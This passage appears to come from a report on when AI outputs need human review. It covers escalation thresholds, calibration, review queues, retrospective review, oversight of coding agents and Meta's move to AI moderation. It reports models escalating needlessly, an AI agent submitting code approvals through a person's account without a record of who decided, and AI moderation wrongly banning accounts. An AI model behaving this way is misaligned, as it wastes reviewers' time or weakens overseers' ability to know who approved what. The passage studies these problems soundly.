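In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such a division in a fact-checking experiment. They first gave 1,501 online participants 30 statements each, along with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

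The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and give people the rest. In a second experiment, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided every statement with the AI's estimate shown to them. Showing people the estimate for the statements they received under the policy improved overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. This supports having people judge uncertain cases without seeing the AI's estimate, at least when that estimate contains little information.

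In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with access to web search. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Giving people every statement would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%.

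With the older model, people had to check about 20 statements for each additional correct answer. With the newer one, they would have to check about 35. Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement, so each additional correct answer from the newer model would take roughly half an hour of human time. That may be reasonable for a medical decision but far too long for a trivia question.

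The researchers predicted the figures for the newer model by assuming that people would react to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were not professional fact-checkers. Some of the newer model's apparent errors may not be errors, because 12 of the 20 that the researchers examined involved statements with wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### When 90% confidence doesn't mean 90%

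A confidence threshold works as intended only if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This match is called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated system gives outputs 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct.

In the running example, the AI should release an output only if it is at least 97.2% likely to be right. Suppose its confidence score is 98% for a group of outputs that are right only 90% of the time. Releasing them loses an average of 200 minutes per case, compared with 86 for reviewing them. Too little confidence wastes less time. If the score is 90% for outputs that are right 99% of the time, reviewing them takes an average of 49 minutes per case, compared with the 20 lost by releasing them.

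Even well-calibrated scores help a reviewer choose what to check only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that reports 95% confidence in everything and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. If right answers do score higher, a company can cope with poor calibration by checking a sample at each score and setting the threshold from the errors it finds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case.

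Language models differ widely in when they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating it. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that Llama tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

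When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate how often they were right. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. An accurate average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true figure of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some online comments.

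A model can make better decisions about when to escalate if it is told how bad an error is and allowed to reason at length. When an error counted as four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Stating this ratio in the prompt or letting the model reason at length barely changed the result, but doing both raised it to 79%. After training on worked calculations, the model was right essentially every time, including on a type of task left out of the training. It had learned to apply the escalation rule, but it still needed the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without that figure, it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

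### How much a reviewer must still check

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured the review burden directly on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and checking whether an account balance matches its transactions. Models from four families did each task in three versions, with three repeats, which produced 5,093 scored elements. In the first version, the model just did the task. The second also required it to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline to answer when the document gave no support. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own work.

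Ahuja asked how many of the outputs a person would have to check, starting with the least confident, to keep the remaining errors within 1%. Ahuja set the confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version | Review burden | Times the limit held | Accuracy before review | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
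| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

Asking for citations and confidence halved the review burden, even though the answers were slightly less accurate. Self-checking seems to reduce the burden further, to 44%, but the saving is doubtful. In hindsight, staying within the limit would have required 47%, so the self-checking version probably left too much unchecked. It broke the limit most often, but four failures against three is too small a difference to show which version is safer.

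The confidence scores did a poor job of separating right elements from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong element, the right one had the higher score about 63% of the time without self-checking and 65% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. For summaries of real company filings, the figure was 52%, so a bank would learn almost nothing from a confidence score on such a summary.

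The plain version's burden of 100% also comes partly from the method, which allows only stated confidence as a reason to skip an output. All the models extracted the terms of a fund without error but got only about 80% of the balance checks right. A firm that had measured this could follow a fixed rule of checking the balances and skipping most of the extractions, without any confidence scores.

This is a small study by one independent researcher. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so a bank's own paperwork would probably produce more errors. The study is still useful evidence that the most accurate version of a system does not necessarily need the least checking.

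### How triggers fail

A confidence threshold can't stop an error that the AI makes with high confidence. In the running example, the trigger misses an average of half an error per hundred cases, which accounts for 10 of the 37 minutes. Comparing answers may not reveal such an error either. Ahuja found that one of the study's answer keys was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers, while another looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The automated checks had all passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only because one result looked implausible.

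Unfamiliar cases need a different trigger. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, where the available information fits more than one answer, from *novelty*, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A model may give a new kind of case a high confidence score because it has no examples to show that the usual pattern fails there. A novelty detector measures how far a case is from the training data. A company can use both the confidence score and the novelty detector, and escalate a case if either flags it.

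Users can also learn to avoid a trigger. A patient who mentions dizziness and then waits two days for a doctor may not mention it next time. An employee who needs approval for purchases above $10,000 can split a $12,000 purchase in two. The trigger then flags fewer cases, which may look like an improvement. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases can show whether users are avoiding a trigger. Triggers that use information the user cannot change, such as pharmacy records, are harder to avoid.

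Flagging too many cases is also a problem, as when Doctronic's chatbot referred harmless renewals to doctors. A useful trigger can become wasteful as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate in the running example falls from 5% to 0.5% and the trigger still flags a fifth of cases, only 2.25% of the flagged outputs are wrong. That is below the break-even rate, so the firm would do better to flag fewer cases or none. Reviewers who rarely find an error may also stop looking closely, as the volunteers did when they searched cluttered images for rare tools.

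### When reviewers are busy

So far, the only drawback of escalating a case has been the time it takes to review. If the case has to join a queue, it also delays every case behind it.

Suppose a team can review an average of 100 cases an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (100 − arrivals per hour) hours. That is 6 minutes at 90 arrivals an hour, 12 minutes at 95, and an hour at 99. At 100 or more, the queue keeps growing.

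A small change to a trigger can therefore make a fast service slow. If the AI handles 500 cases an hour and escalates 18% of them, users wait 6 minutes for a reviewer. If it escalates 19.8%, they wait an hour. Spare capacity is valuable because a team that could clear 110 cases an hour would cut the one-hour wait to less than 6 minutes.

Escalating one more case also causes more delay when reviewers are busier. At 90 arrivals an hour, a slight increase adds about one hour of waiting per additional case, mostly for other people. At 99 arrivals an hour, it adds about 100 hours. A trigger with a fixed threshold does not adjust for this difference.

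Lykouris and Weng (2024) model this problem in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. When a post arrives, the algorithm provisionally keeps or removes it and decides whether to send it for human review. The algorithm has information only on the type of post and how harmful such posts tend to be, while a human reviewer can see how harmful this particular post is.

The algorithm estimates the loss from letting the AI decide what to do with a post. This is the expected harm of keeping the post or the expected loss from removing it, whichever is smaller, multiplied by how long people will go on viewing it. The algorithm then sends the post for review only if a weighted version of this loss is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the next post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people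 can review each type.

Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use do worse. First, thresholds based on average harm send borderline posts to reviewers, who add little when the type of post is predictable, as some borderline types are. A type that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve more attention. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust for the time of day, so they send too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that didn't account for the queue.

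Queues also affect what the system can learn. Reviewers see only the posts the algorithm sends them, so if it wrongly treats a type of post as safe, nobody corrects it. Lykouris and Weng therefore let the algorithm send some posts mainly to learn from the reviewers' verdicts. To avoid wasting reviewers' time, only one such post can wait at a time, and it goes to the front of the queue.

Saketos and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. Their system escalates a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review plus the extra waiting it will cause. It initially treats the model as unreliable, then escalates less readily as expert answers come in. In tests that included medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could clear every question before the next one arrived, but a large difference when they could not.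 The experts in this setup are always right, so it probably overstates what a tired reviewer at the end of a long queue would contribute.

The same problem arises when one person supervises several AI agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider agents that each lack a piece of information, such as a delivery deadline. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can work while it waits for the answer. But its question may delay another agent that has nothing else to do. The best order for answering questions therefore depends on everything that is waiting, and no score calculated for each agent separately can always find that order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other cost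 18–31% less than three common rules for when to ask.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The escalation rule needs an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. A system can usually learn this from its mistakes, but that is too late if the first mistake is fatal.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to avoid any irreparable error and can ask a mentor what to do. Even small risks add up, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so full review would be the only safe arrangement. They also prove that if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent's rate of asking and its added risk compared with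 the mentor can both approach zero over time.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to do useful work. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which, and it gets no second chance. Their agent therefore asks for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise reuses what it has learned. They prove that such an agent eventually does nearly as well as its mentor and needs help less and less often.

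The proof guarantees that the average shortfall will eventually shrink, but this may take a very long time. The rate depends on how many numbers are needed to describe a situation. If one number is enough, halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall takes 16 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about four million times as many. Real agents may learn faster than this, but the guarantee is little reassurance for a medical chatbot whose patients differ in hundreds of ways. The agent must also be able to tell which situations are similar, and it can't distinguish a patient with an undisclosed ulcer from one without an ulcer.

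*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a related approach, in which an agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to pursue its goal. The paper proves that, while the agent is in control, it will not cause any given event that has a simple description unless a mentor has caused it before. The method is theoretical, and finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

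A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that does nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. This removes the need for a mentor, but it is suitable only where doing nothing is safe. A trading program can usually skip a trade, but a chatbot that neither renews a prescription nor refers the patient to a doctor may leave someone without their medicine.

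## When can review wait until after the output is used?

An escalation trigger determines which cases a person reviews, but not whether those cases must wait for the review. If a bank's AI flags an odd transfer, the bank can freeze it until an analyst reviews it (hold for approval) or let it go through and have an analyst review it the next day (retrospective review).

### Who waits and who is harmed

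Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a day, 3% of them wrong, and reviewers go through everything once a day. The average output is 12 hours old when a reviewer reads it. Under hold for approval, all 10,000 users wait an average of 12 hours. Under retrospective review, nobody waits, but 300 wrong outputs are in effect for an average of 12 hours before a reviewer sees them. Holding delays 9,700 people whose outputs were fine in order to protect 300. As the AI improves, holding protects fewer people but delays everyone just as long.

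Reading an output takes reviewers the same time before or after it is used, but reviewing afterwards is easier to schedule. Waits climb steeply when a team is close to full capacity, so a service that holds outputs for review has to pay for spare reviewers. A team that checks afterwards only has to keep up on average, and can work through Monday's rush on Wednesday if it is tolerable for errors to go uncorrected that long. Later reviewers may also know more, because a customer may have complained by then. However, undoing an error usually takes longer than correcting a draft.

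To compare the two, let w be the cost of the user's wait and u the share of an error's harm that is already permanent when the reviewer finds it. If repairs take equally long, retrospective review is better when

w > q × s × u × c

where q is the error rate, s the catch rate and c the cost of an escaped error, as before. In the running example, the right side is 80 minutes × u. If a tenth of the harm is permanent by the time of the check, letting outputs go first costs 8 minutes a case. Holding is then better only if the wait costs the user less than 8 minutes, which is plausible for a draft of next month's newsletter and unlikely for an urgent question to a help desk.

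A late check must also be worth the reviewer's 45 minutes. In the example, it stops being worth that time once a little over 40% of the harm is permanent, unless what the reviewer learns prevents later errors.

### Counting the errors that take effect first

The number of errors that take effect before anyone responds is

cases per day × error rate × days until discovery

An AI service that handles 10,000 cases a day with a 3% error rate makes 600 errors during a two-day review lag. If the errors are unrelated and staff fix each one after two days, about 600 remain uncorrected at any given time. If a faulty update causes them all, 600 cases go wrong before the company can switch it off.

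The lag has to include the time it takes to fix the fault. If a reviewer spots the fault on day two but nobody fixes it until day nine, 2,700 errors take effect. Checking only a small sample can also lengthen the lag. The service that checked 20 outputs a day took 17 days on average to detect that its error rate had tripled. With a lag that long, 5,100 errors would take effect in this example.

The company should then multiply the total harm by the fraction it can't undo. If 600 errors cost $200 each, the permanent loss is $12,000 when the company can recover 90% of the cost and $120,000 when it can recover nothing. Harm often becomes harder to undo with time, so halving the delay before review can cut the permanent loss by more than half.

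### What has to be true for a late check to help

Retrospective review prevents harm only if

- reviewers can find the errors, from the record or from what happened afterwards;
- someone can reverse the effects;
- the company can reach the people affected;
- findings lead to changes, in the individual case and in the system.

A draft change to software usually meets all four conditions. An AI agent writes the change in a separate copy of the code, and nothing reaches users until someone *merges* it, which means adding it to the main version. Even after the merge, a developer can often restore the earlier code in minutes, but that won't bring back customer records that a faulty version deleted or recall emails it sent.

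A social media post is easy to remove, but removal prevents only future views. If a false post gets 80% of its views on the first day, a reviewer who removes it on the second day prevents at most 20% of the total.

Suppose an AI system approves a fraudulent $1,000 refund and the recipient withdraws the money within an hour. Reviewers who check every such refund the next day can prove the mistakes and may stop the same trick from working again, but they can't recover the money.

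A missed emergency is worse. If someone describes chest pain to a health chatbot and it suggests rest, a doctor who reads the transcript the next morning may call too late. If the chat was anonymous, as Doctronic's general health chat is by default, the doctor has no way to contact the person.

The fourth condition is that someone is responsible for the output after its release. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about changes written largely by AI. Respondents' willingness to review such a change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would look after it once it was merged. Without that person, a reviewer who finds a fault later may have nobody to report it to.

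### Buying time before harm becomes permanent

Several designs make retrospective review safer by shrinking one of the terms in the calculation.

*Delayed execution* puts a fixed wait between the decision and its effect. A refund might go out after 24 hours unless someone cancels it. Unlike hold for approval, this doesn't need a reviewer to act on every case. If the company discovers a fault two days after it begins, a one-day delay cuts the errors that have taken effect from 600 to 300, because the company can cancel everything still pending. Users have to wait a day, so the design suits refunds better than emergency advice.

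*Limits on volume or spending* cap the damage. If the AI can pay out at most $10,000 a day and the lag is two days, the company can't lose more than $20,000 in direct payments, even if every one is wrong. The company can set the limit without knowing the error rate.

*Automatic suspension* stops the service when signs of errors accumulate. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate from 0.3% to 3%, and half of all errors promptly produce a complaint or a failed transaction. A rule that suspends the service after 20 such signals in six hours would stop it in a little over three hours on average, after about 40 errors instead of 600. At the normal error rate, the rule would almost never suspend the service by mistake. It doesn't respond to errors that produce no signal, such as a wrong refund that the customer keeps without complaint.

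*Rollback*, which restores an earlier state, requires a record of what each output changed and a backup that the same error can't destroy. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the original data and the recovery data. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed what the agent could access.

*Permissions that widen with a clean record* let a system act alone only after it has done well under closer supervision. Jarmak recommends widening them one step at a time, judging each type of action only on its own record, and permanently keeping a minimum of human approval. By the rule of three, 300 refunds without an error support a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, but they are no evidence that the system can safely close accounts.

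A company can also confine an agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect anything outside. A sandbox protects well but takes work to maintain because someone must configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Software agents offer the best evidence on how people supervise when they no longer approve everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve fewer steps in advance than new users but interrupt more often. They interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

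Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users had received enough help to continue alone. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A falling intervention rate is worrying if people have stopped watching, but not if the agent needs less correction.

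Another limitation of interrupting an agent is that it stops only the steps the agent hasn't yet taken. In Anthropic's data from customers who build on its models, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and couldn't always tell whether one was real or part of a test. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

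Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's default to reflect this difference. An automated check now lets most actions go ahead and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval, a form of automatic suspension.

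Anthropic compared the automated check with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the check would have stopped 89%. Of the 116 that the check would have missed, the testers stopped only six, so requiring human approval as well would have added very little. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, but the results suggest that holding every step for approval can take a lot of time and prevent few errors. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

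Many developers now let an agent work without approving each step, then hold the finished change for review. This makes sense when the agent works in a separate copy of the code. It also moves the waiting to the end, where someone has to read all the finished changes.

### Do AI-written changes pile up?

The clearest account is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

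| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster. By these figures, the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size, author and month. Human review was therefore a bottleneck, and the company got around it mainly by sending more changes through automated review.

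*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports the same pressure at Anthropic, where output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and code review had become a bottleneck, so many changes were only skimmed. Anthropic's automated reviewer raised the share of changes with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, though a person still has to approve them. Anthropic sells this reviewer, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the numbers from He and colleagues are consistent with its account.

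*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, in open-source projects, 57.7% of merged changes from agents were merged within six minutes of their creation. Merged changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The wait also depends on the agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot.

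A short queue can mean that nobody is reviewing. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes written by agents, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. AI doesn't seem to be the cause, because within the same projects people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of those written by humans. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Some developers may also have read the agent's code before submitting it, which these records wouldn't show.

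Sorting the review queue can help when reviewers are short of time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that predicts review effort from simple signals such as file type and the size of the change. The 20% of agents' changes it selects include 69% of those that will take the most effort. This can keep a reviewer from spending an afternoon on a hopeless change, but a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous.

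*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that went further and made human review before merging optional. Codex wrote all the code for the team's product, with about 1,500 merged changes in five months. The team reasoned that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." People's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then turned its standards into automatic rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

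Retrospective review worked as intended here because a finding changed what happened next. But the product was a test version with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so mistakes had unusually minor consequences. Lopopolo warns that the approach would be irresponsible in a team that produces changes slowly.

### Is later review only record-keeping?

Reviewing output after it is in use sometimes only documents what went wrong, but hold for approval can have the same weakness. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the records of a financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks, all 263 non-bot merges into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's, as the rules required. Yet for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision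 in some of those cases and left it to the agent in others, but nobody had recorded which.

Manji's two engineers said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines. This is one reason a late check can be more useful than early approval, since by then the reviewer can compare the output with what happened.

Data on later corrections are hard to interpret. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo stayed flat as human review declined. The automated reviewers may have been good substitutes, or the human reviews may have caught little. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, so less human attention could also keep the share down. Results elsewhere vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that within 90 days, developers undid Codex's changes about half as often as human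 ones, and those of another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites research in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed corrective maintenance at about 1.5 times the rate. Counting undone changes therefore misses some of the work that errors create.

A better test is to check whether a reviewer would have caught problems that are known to have caused harm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised or whether anyone would have acted on its warnings.

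A company could run an experiment to find out whether review can wait for its service. Suppose it picks 2,000 outputs at random, has staff review half of them the next day, and leaves the other half unreviewed. At an error rate of 3%, each half starts with about 30 errors. If reviewers catch 80% and someone corrects the errors they find, about six remain in the reviewed half a month later, compared with 30 in the other. If no one corrects them, both halves still have about 30. The company should also compare the losses in each half, because correcting the record of a mistaken refund doesn't recover the money.

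This comparison leaves out the benefit of improving the system, because improvements would help both halves equally. To measure that benefit, the company could introduce late review at some branches before others and see whether the errors reviewers report become less common there.

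## What has content moderation shown?

Large social media platforms have used partial supervision for years. A photo posted to Instagram normally appears at once, software decides whether it can stay, and people review a small share of cases, often after many users have seen the post.

### Why nobody reads everything first

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions that eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, reported to a European Union database in the second half of 2025. Each restricted something, such as a post, an advert or an account. That is about 3.4 million decisions a day, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts.

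Large companies could afford that. But full review also means reading every harmless post before it appears, and the database doesn't include those. If platforms restricted one post in a hundred, they would need roughly 360,000 reviewers on shift every day for the EU alone. Each reply in a conversation would have to wait for approval, and live video would be impossible.

Reviewing posts can also harm the reviewers, a problem that prescription services don't have. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed more than 20 million posts in one quarter of 2025 under its rule on violent and graphic content alone. When software removes such a post unaided, no employee has to look at it.

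### The route of one post

An Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules generally prohibit images of uncovered nipples but allow them for medical purposes. The case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on disputed moderation decisions. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes what went wrong.

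First, a *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, checked the picture for nudity. The software failed to account for the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image and immediately removed the post.

If the score had been less certain, the post could have gone to the third step, a queue for human review. Meta later improved how its software reads text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed.

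The fourth step is an appeal, in which the user asks Meta to reconsider. The last is measurement, in which reviewers label a random sample of what users saw. A single post can therefore go through an escalation trigger, retrospective review and sampling without ever being held for approval.

### Which posts people see first

Meta orders posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how quickly they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. The company doesn't publish a formula, but multiplying the three factors shows how a post that probably breaks no rule can be reviewed first. Suppose a spam post is 90% likely to break the rules and will get 2,000 more views, while a possible threat is 20% likely to break them and will get 400. If a view of a real threat does 50 times as much harm as a view of spam, the spam scores 1,800 and the threat 4,000, so the threat goes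 first even though fewer people will see it.

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or only mildly objectionable. The newer review order uses their time better, but a post with a low score may wait a long time for a reviewer or never reach one. Lykouris and Weng's work on queues suggests that a good order also depends on how busy the reviewers are.

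### Counting what users see

Like Pinterest, Meta tracks what its system misses by estimating *prevalence*, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking posts. A post with a million views therefore counts for much more than one with ten. If reviewers label 10,000 views and find seven violations, the estimate is 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.14%.

Prevalence doesn't measure wrongful removals, because a removed post gets no more views. A platform could appear to improve by deleting everything doubtful, which would lower its prevalence. To find wrongful removals, the platform has to draw a second sample from the posts it removed and have people decide those cases again.

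### Meta replaces its first reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for this work. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supply moderators.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to the police. Meta promised to switch to AI only where it had consistently done better than existing methods. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

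*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that large language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company intended AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

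Some employees told the newspaper that Meta was moving too fast, that the models still blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejected the criticism. It also denied that it was making the change to help pay for its AI investments, though the change could save it billions of dollars.

The test results are plausible, but they are hard to interpret without the underlying error rate. Making 13% fewer errors than people could mean getting 8.7% of decisions wrong instead of 10%, or 0.87% instead of 1%. Meta also judges a model by comparing its decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers, so a mistake the model shares with them wouldn't count as an error.

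Meta was also changing models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Any tests of Gemini are weak evidence about Muse Spark.

If the results hold for most posts, having people do the first review costs more and makes the average decision worse. People are then more useful for handling appeals and unusual cases and checking samples of the model's work.

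The next dispute was over appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises a New York Times investigation from July. In March, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. Meta also banned another user's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, and restored them only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

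Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. This reply is a reasonable defence of the new models but doesn't address the complaint about appeals. Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision in this kind of case, but Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated.

### Comparing platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures, and the reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common format. The table combines figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected with figures from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish ministry study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. *Precision* is the share of the automated system's detections that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all violations that the system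 detects, much like a reviewer's catch rate.

| Platform | Stated precision | Stated recall | Complaints per month | Complaints that succeed | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 98% | 94% | 2,513,000 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 1,413,000 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 1,082,000 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 99.8% | 99% | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
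| YouTube | 86% | 0.15% | 67,000 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 55,000 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 21,000 | 12% | 11 hours |

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, even though its systems missed almost half of all violations. Both figures can be right. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the software finds 52 of them but wrongly flags two harmless posts. The 48 missed violations and two false flags add up to 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so accuracy rounds to 100%. When violations are rare, accuracy depends very little on how many of them a system finds.

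YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for videos and other user content, and over 99.9% for adverts. Taken literally, the lower figure would mean that its software misses nearly every violation by users, so YouTube may be measuring something different from the other platforms.

The share of decisions made by software is even harder to compare across platforms. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the EU database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X labelled almost all its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared.

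The European Commission expected the common format to let outsiders check the reports against the database. That part has worked, and the checks exposed large contradictions. For example, YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000 of them.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

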